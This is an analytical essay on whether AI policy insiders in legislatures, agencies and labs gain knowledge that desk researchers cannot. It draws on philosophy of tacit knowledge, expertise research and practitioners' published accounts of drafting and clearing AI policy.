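# What AI policy practitioners learn on the inside: tacit and relational knowledge, and the risks of capture and narrowed strategy

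## The claim and the people it concerns

AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, technical standards and company rules that govern how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Some people work on it inside the institutions that write those rules: legislatures, government agencies and frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models). Others study it from universities and think tanks, mostly by reading. Those who have worked inside these institutions often say the job taught them things they could not have learned by reading.

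Insiders claim to learn what is feasible, who decides, and how officials think. A feasibility judgement here means an estimate of whether a proposal would pass if someone pushed for it, and whether anyone would carry it out. Some of what insiders claim to know would be tacit knowledge, which a person can use to act or judge but cannot fully put into words. Some would be relational knowledge, which concerns particular people and the ties between them, such as whom a senator trusts on chip exports. Some may just be ordinary facts that nobody has bothered to publish.

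### One case for each part

The first kind of inside knowledge concerns feasibility. In 2025 Dean Ball was a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where he led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball describes the kind of request a new staffer gets. A department finds $27 million in unspent funds for "technology modernization". It has three months to spend the money and a use in mind, and it wants to know what the White House would prefer. A good answer has to comply with all of the numerous statutes that restrict the funds. A think tank could easily suggest ten worthwhile uses, but most of them would perhaps be unlawful or too slow. The statutes are public, though, so the staffer's advantage is mainly knowing that someone is asking and that the answer is due today.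 Ball estimates that a staffer gets 20 or 30 minutes for such a question on the first day and, with luck, five by the end of the first month.

The best recent example of who decides AI policy comes from an executive order that President Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. The order would have set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. The White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing ceremony, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, who had already left his post as the White House's AI czar. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke with Trump in the final hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*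 (2026).

Nobody could have picked out Sacks from an organisation chart, but the case also shows the limits of inside knowledge. One official said that the call came "unbeknownst to anybody". Earlier that week Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and had reportedly indicated no opposition to the testing scheme, according to Fortune (2026). So at least some of the people closest to the order misread its chances, while anyone could find out online the same day who had been talking to the president. The calls did not settle the matter either. By 2 June there was a new order. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The version abandoned in May had allowed up to 90.

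Knowledge of how officials think is harder to trace to a single event. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that congressional staff keep arriving with the same problem, "my boss wants to do something on AI", and no further direction. Such a staffer presumably has much more use for a bill the boss could introduce than for a careful survey of risks. Ball makes a related point about the White House in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He says that the chief of staff's time horizon there is about ten days and that the building is a poor place to develop new ideas, so people have to bring their ideas in "fully baked". Researchers who send officials open questions, however interesting, have therefore misunderstood what those officials need.

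### The posts and the ways into them

From here on, "embedded practitioner" means someone who works on AI policy inside a legislature, agency or frontier lab, whether as staff, fellow or secondee. People in different posts can see quite different things.

In the US Congress, staff work either for a single member or for a committee. Members' staff cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting, according to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. White House staff are closer to the president but often have little formal authority. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) controls no budget, and had 25 or 30 people when Ball left. Its influence came from calling meetings, drafting documents, and being useful to people with more power. Agencies run the programmes and write the detailed rules. Political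 appointees lead them and usually leave with the president who chose them, while career civil servants stay.

Government AI institutes are a newer kind of employer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under agreements with the labs. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

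Inside the labs, policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's positions, while safety staff test models and advise on whether and how to release them. They see unreleased systems and internal arguments that even a well-placed government official may not see.

Semi-insiders meet officials regularly without being on the payroll. They include Hammond and Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group started with no contacts in Parliament and held more than 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026.

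Desk researchers work mainly from documents, data and published studies, and hold no post in the institutions they study. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* describes a typical way into this work. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, settle on a question with a supervisor, and write a report or article. What these researchers can know depends partly on what insiders release, so a gap between what the two groups know can arise simply because an institution stops publishing. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking that CAISI resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

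Several organisations place people in these posts. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, has placed more than 80 fellows in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks since 2022, and took on another 35 in 2026. According to Rutgers University, it pays for one to two years of full-time work. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, while a new senior level is for people with 12 or more years of experience, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, including one working on chip export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another on AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz. In Europe, the Talos Fellowship combines training in AI policy with a placement.

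Direct hiring is the other route. Congressional offices often require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*. Federal agencies are slower, and their pay tops out at around $250,000, which America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what industry offers. CAISI also takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

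People are often insiders and desk researchers at different points in their careers, which complicates any comparison between the two groups. Ball did most of the research behind the Action Plan before joining the White House. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Booth describes moving from a fellowship on the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff to a computer science professorship, and how the Senate work changed Booth's research agenda.

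### A weak version and a strong one

"You can't learn this from outside" can mean two quite different things.

The weak version of the claim is that insiders learn what is feasible, who decides and how officials think sooner and with less effort than anyone else, but a determined outsider could catch up. 80,000 Hours takes roughly this view. It says that an office's formal powers are easy to look up and its informal influence is harder to see, but outsiders can get some sense of that influence by talking with people in the field and reading good commentary.

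The strong version of the claim is that desk researchers cannot learn these things, however many interviews they conduct, because the knowledge comes only from doing the work. García Martínez leans toward this view. She compares briefing lawmakers to playing tennis, and says that reading about the sport and watching it did not improve her serve. "Real understanding comes from doing", she writes.

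Ball's experience gives some support to both versions of the claim. He sought out former OSTP staff from every administration back to Bill Clinton's second term, and they told him that job titles count for less in the White House than being someone others want in the room. He found this entirely true, and the advice is now in a public transcript. This knowledge could be passed on by talking, as the weak version predicts. But running a meeting to coordinate the agencies looks more like a skill he had to learn by practice. He says his first was a disaster and that he was getting the hang of it only by the second or third.

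The weak version still matters, because learning something late can be as bad as not learning it at all. An outsider who learned on Thursday evening that Sacks had objected that morning knew the same fact as the White House staff but could do nothing with it. The effort required also matters, since few desk researchers can spend months tracking down former officials for each question they study.

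### What the evidence has to show

Practitioners' testimony that they learned a lot on the inside does not settle much, because people rarely say they learned nothing from a demanding job. Four separate questions need answers.

1. *Do insiders believe different things from desk researchers?* If both give the same estimates of which bills will pass, there is little special knowledge to explain. A difference would not prove knowledge either. It could come from party, from employer, or from the sort of person who applies.
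2. *Are insiders more accurate?* When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to some British MPs and staffers, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians have since backed it. That is one case, and the campaign itself reports it, but it is exactly the kind of judgement on which insiders should do well.
3. *Can the knowledge be passed on?* Ball used AI to simulate how agencies would object to his drafts before he sent them. He does not say how often the simulation was right. If it was often right, a fair amount of how agencies think must already be available in text.
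4. *What does getting the knowledge do to the person's judgement?* Someone could become better informed about Washington and worse at deciding what to ask of it.

The last of these raises the risk of capture, the bending of public policy toward the interests of the industry it is meant to govern. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials may come to see things as the companies do. The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and the firms it regulates, or the lobbyists who approach it. Leung's move from OpenAI to the British government is an example, though it is not by itself evidence of whose interests she serves. Under a new American scheme, the US Tech Force, firms such as Oracle, Palantir and Meta are to lend employees to the government with a guarantee of their old jobs afterwards, according to PYMNTS.

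Fellowships attract the same suspicion. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for Horizon fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon disputes this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports both positions. But the usual alternative is hardly more independent. Transformer reports that briefings sponsored by AI companies fill the gap where Congress lacks its own experts.

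Another worry concerns the Overton window, the range of proposals that politicians can back at a given time without looking extreme. Insiders learn its limits, but they may also start to treat those limits as fixed and stop proposing anything beyond them. The MPs and staffers who warned ControlAI against using the word "extinction" may have described the window accurately as it stood in 2024, but they were wrong about whether it could move.

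### What turns on the answer

Someone with a technical degree could take a congressional fellowship, a policy job at a lab, or a research post. If the strong version is true, that person should probably spend some years inside, even if that means lower pay, long hours and, in many American posts, a lasting association with one party. If only the weak version is true, a researcher with good contacts might get most of the benefit and keep the freedom to publish. And if inside work reliably distorts judgement, it would be wise to form views before going inside, as Ball did, and to plan a date for leaving.

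The choice between working in government and working at a lab depends on what someone wants to learn. Two years at a lab may teach them a great deal about how a company decides to release a model but very little about how a Senate committee marks up a bill. Knowledge of particular people also becomes outdated. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its plan to have a former Anthropic researcher run CAISI and picked Chris Fall instead, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that Fall resigned three months after taking the job, so anyone who had spent the spring learning what the director wanted had to start over.

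A funder that supports people on all three paths faces the same question with more money at stake. García Martínez quotes an estimate from a 2025 post by a writer called Mass_Driver that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Mass_Driver thinks this is backwards. Whether that is right depends partly on whether those researchers can learn what is feasible by asking. If they can, the cheap remedy is to fund exit interviews, reviews by former staff, and travel to Washington. Otherwise, much of their work will keep going into proposals that no office could adopt, and the money would do more good paying for people to spend time inside.

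## Why some knowledge of government goes unwritten

Long before anyone worked on AI policy, philosophers and social scientists were debating whether practical knowledge can be put into words. The strong version of the insiders' claim depends on that debate, because it requires knowledge that documents and interviews cannot convey. People often cite the same few writers to show that such knowledge exists, but only some of them support the strong version. Others describe knowledge that anyone could write down in a sentence.

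### Rules and the ability to use them

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering true propositions and then applying them. He gives the example of a strong chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and may still play badly.

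Ryle argues that the weak player needs more than to recall the right maxim at the right moment. Picking a maxim that fits the position and seeing how to apply it are also things a player can do well or badly. If doing them well required considering another proposition, choosing and applying that one would require yet another, and nobody could ever make a move. At some point a person must be able to act well without first considering a proposition.

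A new Senate staffer can memorise "never surprise the committee chair" in a few seconds, but it is much harder to know whether a small change to an amendment on chip exports would count as a surprise. Ryle holds that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person succeeds. Hearing the explanation doesn't make the listener skilled, though. That takes exercises, criticism and examples. This view fits García Martínez's remark about tennis, but it doesn't show that the practice has to take place in a legislature. A researcher can also practise by drafting mock amendments and having a former committee lawyer criticise them.

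Snowdon challenged Ryle's distinction in a 2003 address to the Aristotelian Society, as Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson had done two years earlier. Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to do it. But they add that the person must grasp the fact in a practical way. Memorising maxims would not achieve that, so I doubt the dispute matters much for policy work.

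Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, writes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". He explains that people rely on many particulars while attending to the whole that those particulars make up. A batsman who looks at the bat, for example, misses the ball. Judgement works the same way, as when people recognise a mood in a face but can say only vaguely which features gave it away. Medical students read about symptoms in a textbook but learn to recognise the disease at the bedside. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. A staffer who leaves a meeting convinced that an agency's lawyer has turned against a draft may be equally unable to explain why.

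Some knowledge that people "cannot tell" can sometimes be drawn out with help, though. Polanyi accepts that careful study can identify parts of a skill and that this helps with training. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers used structured interviews about particular incidents to draw out a list of cues. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. So when policy practitioners cannot explain a judgement at first, a better interviewer may still be able to help them explain it.

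Michael Oakeshott, writing about politics, comes closest to the strong version. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) he distinguishes technical knowledge, which people can formulate as rules and put in a book, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A good cook has both kinds, but a cookery book contains only the first. Practical knowledge, he says, "can neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired", and the only way to acquire it is continuous contact with someone who practises it. If he is right, a desk researcher has no substitute for a post inside government. But Oakeshott argues from examples such as cookery and piano playing, and the case of the nurses counts against his claim that contact is the only way, because interviewers turned what had looked like pure bedside experience into lessons.

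Apprenticeship also has a drawback. *Tradition and Practical Knowledge*, an essay on Polanyi and Oakeshott, quotes a passage on how apprentices pick up rules that even the master does not know explicitly, which they can do only by surrendering "uncritically" to imitation. An apprentice in a Senate office would therefore absorb the office's mistakes along with its skills and have trouble telling them apart.

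### Facts that go out of date

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay on economic planning, Friedrich Hayek describes "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who fills half-empty steamers and a person who knows of a machine that is partly idle. Such knowledge isn't hard to put into words, but it is scattered among many people and changes constantly. It is also lost in statistics, which lump together items that differ in ways that matter for a particular decision.

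Knowing about Ball's $27 million in unspent funds, or about a phone call to the president, is very like knowing about Hayek's idle machine. Anyone could state either fact in a sentence, but it would be nearly worthless a week later. Hayek's argument therefore supports the weak version of the claim.

Hayek also argued that the "man on the spot" needs more than local knowledge to decide well, because each decision has to fit with what others are doing elsewhere. In a market, prices convey much of that information. A House staffer has no similar measure of how much the Senate or the EU currently cares about AI. A desk researcher who follows several institutions may well know more about how they fit together than someone who works in just one.

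In a passage from *Seeing Like a State* quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, the political scientist James C. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical skill and acquired intelligence in a changing environment. One of the book's main cases is German scientific forestry. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with stands of a single species, which were easier to count and manage. Scott quotes a forester who said the first generation of spruce benefited from the deep root channels and rich humus left by the old hardwoods. The second generation rooted in shallower, poorer soil.

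Scott's argument is hard to use in support of government insiders, because in his account officials work from simplified pictures while locals have the practical knowledge, or metis. A White House staffer may have excellent metis about the White House but usually has only secondhand knowledge of how a hospital or a small AI company would cope with a new reporting rule.

### A secret draft, an unstated veto, the feel of a meeting

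The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, and spent the next four decades untangling what "tacit" means. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret or because nobody sees the need.
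- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Science might one day describe it in full.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, as the rules of a living language do. Nobody can foresee a way of spelling it out completely.

The first name is confusing because relational tacit knowledge is different from relational knowledge, such as knowing who trusts whom. A secret test result is relational tacit knowledge, even though it isn't about relationships between people.

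The simplest case of inside knowledge is a secret draft. Suppose five officials are circulating an executive order on model testing. Everything they know that outsiders don't is in the text, so if the draft leaks, any desk researcher can learn it within hours.

An unstated veto can also be relational tacit knowledge. For example, a senior budget official may intend to block any AI bill that creates a new agency but never have said so in public. Colleagues know this but don't mention it, perhaps because they assume everyone knows. Collins calls this "mismatched saliences", where the person who knows doesn't realise what the other needs to hear, and the other doesn't know what to ask. One well-aimed interview question could bring out such knowledge. The case is harder if the official has not yet formed a view and colleagues can predict the objection only from long acquaintance, because their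 knowledge is then partly judgement, which they may struggle to explain.

Reading a meeting takes both somatic and collective knowledge. Reading a face and timing an interruption at the speed of conversation are partly bodily skills, and a trial lawyer or union negotiator would already have many of them on the first day. The collective knowledge is harder to bring from elsewhere. It includes knowing that "we'd want to look at that carefully" means no in this particular office, or how hard a junior person may press a point before it becomes rude. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, gives the example of a martial artist who could win by smashing the opponent's head with a baseball bat. This would work, and only the group's shared standards make it a wrong move.

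So only the somatic and collective kinds support the strong version, and most of the support comes from the collective kind, because somatic skill can be practiced almost anywhere while collective knowledge takes time among the people who share it. Even then, a government job may not be essential, since a semi-insider who meets the same officials every week also spends time among them.

Classified material is a special case, and an important one in AI policy. The law may forbid an official ever to repeat the result of a secret model evaluation, so interviews would not reveal it. This does not support the strong version, because declassifying one page would end the insider's advantage. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that secrets deserve more attention than Collins gives them, since they show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be.

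Insiders are poorly placed to tell which kind of tacit knowledge they have. Collins points out that relational tacit knowledge looks and feels just like the other two kinds until someone spells it out. People get it through contact with someone who knows, and the three kinds usually occur together. A former congressional fellow who says "you had to be there" is probably right about how the learning happened, but can't tell from the experience alone whether a frank ten-page memo would have taught them nearly as much.

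Collins's best-documented case shows how much personal contact can achieve, and how quickly. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals kept ringing for a very long time after being struck. The team reported quality factors (Q), a measure of this ringing, of up to 400 million, while no laboratory elsewhere had got above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) follows a Glasgow group that spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted one of the Russians for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. After a second Russian visit in 1999, the Glasgow group measured a Q above 100 million, and one of its members later did the same at Stanford with no Russian present.

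The visits had also built trust, well before any result justified it. The Glasgow team spent three weeks failing with a crystal their visitor had left, then heard from him that it was not as good as he had said. They still believed him. "You either trust them or you don't", the team's leader told Collins. A measurement eventually confirmed that the trust was well placed. Someone on secondment to an agency or a lab may come to trust colleagues in much the same way, but often has no comparable way to test whether they are right.

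### When experience improves judgement

A person can have plenty of tacit knowledge and still judge badly. Kahneman and Klein came to this problem with opposite experiences of intuitive judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered a single course of action, imagined how it would play out, and acted if it seemed to work. They did this well, drawing on more than a decade of remembered patterns. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he felt just as sure after figures from the training school indicated that his assessments were almost worthless.

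Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition but mostly agreed. They conclude that it deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had a real chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. How confident the person feels is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

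Some parts of policy work meet these conditions, and others fall far short. An adviser with two meetings a week has about a hundred a year and learns within the hour how each one went. The same adviser may see only a few major AI statutes in a career and will learn their effects years later. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Anyone who judged then that a clause would work had to wait until August 2024 for the law to enter into force, and longer for most of its duties to start. Between those dates, ChatGPT appeared and legislators added rules for general-purpose models.

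Scott makes a similar comparison between forestry and growing maize. Seeing the results of three rotations of trees might take 200 years, or the working lives of about six foresters, while three rotations of maize take three years. Policy practitioners can likewise see the results of meetings much sooner than the results of statutes.

Having only a few cases also makes it hard to separate skill from luck. If an adviser predicts the fate of five major bills, someone tossing a coin would have about a 19% chance of getting at least four right. If the adviser instead predicts the outcomes of a hundred meetings and gets at least 80 right, the chance of doing that well with a coin is below one in a billion. Even after a career of predicting statutes, neither the adviser nor an employer can be sure that the adviser had any skill.

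The two conditions suggest roughly how far to trust different judgements. The frequencies and delays here are illustrative, and only scored predictions could confirm the last column.

| Insider's judgement | Chances to practise | Wait for the result | Trust it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a familiar official will react to a draft | Dozens a year | Hours or days | High, while that official stays in post |
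| Whether an agency will clear a document on time | Dozens a year | Weeks | High, until staff or procedures change |
| Whether a bill will survive its next committee vote | Several a year | Weeks or months | Moderate |
| Whether a major AI statute will pass | A few in a career | Months or years | Slightly more than a well-informed outsider's |
| Whether the statute will achieve its purpose | A few in a career | Years, with other causes mixed in | No more than an outsider's with the same evidence |

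Even the feedback in the table's top row is imperfect. An adviser learns within the hour how a meeting seemed to go, but officials are often polite to people whose advice they plan to ignore. Finding out whether the official acted on the advice takes longer, and the answer is less clear. An adviser could hold 500 meetings and become very good at making them pleasant without learning how to influence policy. Confidence may also carry over to the judgments lower in the table. An adviser who is usually right about the chair's mood may feel just as sure about what a licensing law would do to the industry in 2032, and Kahneman's experience with the officer candidates suggests that feeling sure would not show that the prediction was reliable.

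Experts can improve their judgements by applying their own rules consistently. In a study that Kahneman and Klein recount, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's past judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. Similarly, an adviser who checks every proposal against a written list of the five things that usually cause proposals to fail might do better than by relying on intuition. The list would also be available to people outside government.

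### What "feasible" means

Insiders most often claim to know what is feasible, which can mean several things. The policy scholar Giandomenico Majone, in *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975), treats a policy as feasible if it satisfies all the constraints on the problem. He groups the political constraints into limited political resources, limits on how a policy may distribute gains and losses, and institutional rules.

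If a bill requires tests of AI models before release, a desk researcher can look up which committees have jurisdiction and how many votes the Senate needs to end debate, and can estimate which companies would bear the costs. It is much harder for the researcher to find out whether any senator has time to work on the bill this spring and favours to call in for it. An insider should have the biggest advantage here, because this is the kind of knowledge Hayek described, and it stays useful for a few weeks.

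In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith argue that feasibility depends on who is acting. They divide a feasibility claim into four parts: an agent, an action, an outcome and a context. For example, a CAISI official cannot create a licensing system for frontier models, but Congress may be able to. They also distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, such as economic, institutional and cultural obstacles, which only make it less likely. Almost everything a staffer calls "impossible" faces only soft constraints.

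To compare options that no hard constraint rules out, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith ask how likely success is *if the agent tries*. This differs from forecasting whether something will happen. If a proposal never passes without a serious push, then

chance of adoption = chance that someone tries × chance of success if they try.

Suppose a proposal has a 5% chance of getting a serious push and a 40% chance of adoption if it gets one. Its overall chance of adoption is then 2%. An insider who sees about two in a hundred such proposals pass could reasonably bet against the next one, but would be wrong to call it infeasible, because a serious push would succeed 40% of the time. Insiders can also make the opposite error of being too optimistic, because people tend to push where they expect to win, and the success rate of the proposals they choose may overstate the chances of the rest.

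A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. The psychologist Robin Hogarth retells a story from the physician Lewis Thomas about an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease himself. Similarly, if an adviser tells senators that a bill will fail, they may decline to sponsor it, and the adviser will seem to have been right when it fails. If ControlAI had taken the early advice to drop the word "extinction", the staffers who gave it would never have found out that they were wrong.

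Feasibility therefore depends partly on what people try. A serious attempt can leave behind allies and a finished text, which make the next attempt easier. It can also fail, use up favours and put opponents on alert, so an insider who advises waiting may be right. But officials almost never see what would have come of the steps they didn't attempt. Since most of their attempts are modest, they learn far more about small steps than about large ones.

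## What officials and advocates say they learned

Since 2025, a White House adviser, several congressional fellows and aides, the departing chief scientist of a government AI institute and a French advocate have published accounts of their work on AI policy. They describe how they learned what is feasible, who decides and how officials think. Much of this would have been hard to find out without their jobs or contacts, but some of it was already in print. Each lesson therefore raises the question of whether a careful reader of documents could have known it.

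### Getting a text approved

Dean Ball says that writing the AI Action Plan was by far the easiest part of producing it. He wrote most of the first draft in his first two weeks or so at the White House, and the plan the administration unveiled on 23 July 2025 was not very different. The hard part was "clearance", getting each agency to approve the text. The plan made more than 90 recommendations for agencies to carry out, and Ball's office could not order them to do anything.

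In Hyperdimensional, Ball explains how a staffer gets clearance. The staffer first works out which agencies have a stake in the policy, which is harder than it sounds. The staffer then finds someone helpful in each agency, learns what that person and the rest of the agency want and where those aims clash with other agencies', and settles the main points with each contact privately. By the time everyone meets, they have agreed on the goals and can spend the meeting on details. Some agencies make this much harder by routing all contact with the White House through their top offices.

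Ball describes the process in more detail in his interview with Statecraft. He is the only guest and the interviewer is a friend, so the interview does not independently confirm the essay. He says he sent each agency only the lists of recommendations that mentioned it, even once, with the paragraph introducing each list, rather than the whole plan. This turned one large review into between 20 and 40 small ones running at the same time. Ball wanted to avoid leaks, delays and stray comments from career officials he knew nothing about. By late April the text was about 75% similar to the final version, and he spent the next two and a half months working with the agencies, often in person.

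A reader of the published plan could not have worked out any of this. Once Ball described it, anyone could learn it in an hour, so it is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, knowledge that went unsaid until someone asked. But Ball gave the interview after he had left the White House. A researcher who wanted to change the plan in May 2025 needed to know then that the Commerce Department was reviewing nearly all of it and other agencies only fragments. They also needed the name of the right person at Commerce, which Ball still has not published.

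Ball seems to have needed practice to run the meetings. A more experienced West Wing staffer had to rescue his disastrous first one, but after the fourth a veteran colleague congratulated him warmly. Over so few meetings, he may have become better at chairing, which he could have practised elsewhere, or he may have got to know the people around the table. He doesn't separate the two. The colleague was also praising how the meeting went, before anyone could know what the agencies would do afterwards.

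Feasibility is different in Congress, where a staffer's first problem is often finding a second senator to support a bill. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher formerly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in 2023 and 2024. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes work on the Consumers LEARN AI Act. The act, one of the least controversial AI bills, would have the Commerce Department write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and run a public campaign.

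Kelly's office wanted a Republican to co-lead the bill, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee. Wagstaff (2025) listed the replies in an earlier talk. They included "Can you make it cost $0?" and "Sorry, you're not on Commerce." One office was focused on a different AI topic, and another might co-sponsor the bill but did not want to lead it. Eventually Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed, and the two senators introduced the bill on 30 July 2024. It did not pass in that Congress, and its supporters reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another AI education bill.

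The printed bill names Kelly and Rounds but doesn't record the refusals. Those are more useful to anyone planning a similar bill, because estimating how likely a push for a proposal is to succeed requires knowing about the pushes that failed, and offices rarely publish those. But the knowledge was easy to pass on, since Wagstaff fitted it onto one slide. Wagstaff learned what it takes to get a bill introduced, but had no chance that year to learn what it takes to get one enacted.

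Public records are better for that later stage. Wagstaff lists the AI provisions that did become law in the same Congress, including a pilot programme on AI for aerial refuelling, in the annual defence bill, and AI training for air traffic control, in a bill renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. Most were small parts of much larger bills. A desk researcher could compile this list from congress.gov and conclude that a modest AI proposal does better as part of someone else's larger bill. Wagstaff recommends the site's free alerts to scientists who want to follow AI legislation.

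### Finding the people who decide

Ball told Statecraft that it helped to be wanted in the room and to be the person writing the document. When two agencies wanted incompatible wording, the writer chose between them.

A careful reader could already have known that the drafter has power. The interviewer reminded Ball that Tom Kalil, the second-in-command at the same office under President Obama, had talked about keeping a list of working principles on a whiteboard, including "Own the paper". But that reader would have struggled to find out who the drafter was in a given month. In late May 2025, for example, Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council, and anything vaguely related to AI passed to Ball by default. Ball thinks this made his office stronger inside the White House and perhaps weaker in dealings with the agencies, because it could no longer count on the council's backing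 against a cabinet secretary. An outsider who read about the reorganisation would have had trouble predicting either effect.

Ball also says officials sometimes classify a discussion to keep people out of it. If they set the level at top secret and meet in a secure room, fewer agencies can take part. He wonders whether the National Science Foundation has such a room. An outside researcher would naturally assume that the meeting was secret because the information was sensitive, and could easily misread why an agency had no say. Ball gives no specific case, so readers have only his word for how common this is.

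Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a semi-insider who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), regularly meets ministers' advisers. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), he writes that almost all the people who matter for AI policy in France are in the executive branch, for two main reasons. First, the EU's AI Act already covers most of what a French AI law would, so the important legislating took place in Brussels. Second, the French president is directly elected and appoints a prime minister who usually isn't a member of parliament, so someone who briefs backbenchers is less likely to reach a future head of government than in Britain.

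Segerie says the Élysée, the president's office, sets the long-term direction, including the theme of an international summit. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute works on, what France puts on the G7's agenda, and whether it supports changes to the EU's AI rules. He would therefore rather brief the two or three people who matter in the executive than copy ControlAI's campaign among parliamentarians. But if he had three times the staff, he says, he would put a third of them on a campaign like that.

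A political scientist who had never met a French official could have worked out much the same list from the constitution and the AI Act, but not the names of the two or three people, which Segerie does not publish. He offers two American names as examples of hidden decision-makers, betting that his readers had not heard of them until Anthropic's Fable model became a political issue. One is Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. But the Statecraft interviewer had cited press reports from May 2025 that Lutnick was personally approving every Commerce Department contract above $100,000. Anyone who followed the department already knew that decisions there went up to the Secretary, so some decision-makers seem hidden to AI researchers mainly because those researchers follow AI news rather than the departments themselves.

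Segerie admits that his kind of access is fragile. It depends on who is advising the minister this year and will probably disappear on election day. His knowledge of those advisers will then lose most of its value, unlike what someone can learn by reading the constitution.

In May 2024 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Commitments, which led most of them to publish safety frameworks. Segerie lists "who negotiated" these commitments among the things outsiders don't know. Part of the answer is now public in *Reflections on AISI*, where Geoffrey Irving, the departing chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recalls that officials wanted his help with the wording within his first few days, to make sure the technical details were right. The commitments themselves don't show that a newly arrived technical researcher checked them. His account suggests that the institute's scientists,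 as well as the diplomats, may be worth contacting for outsiders who want to improve the next such text.

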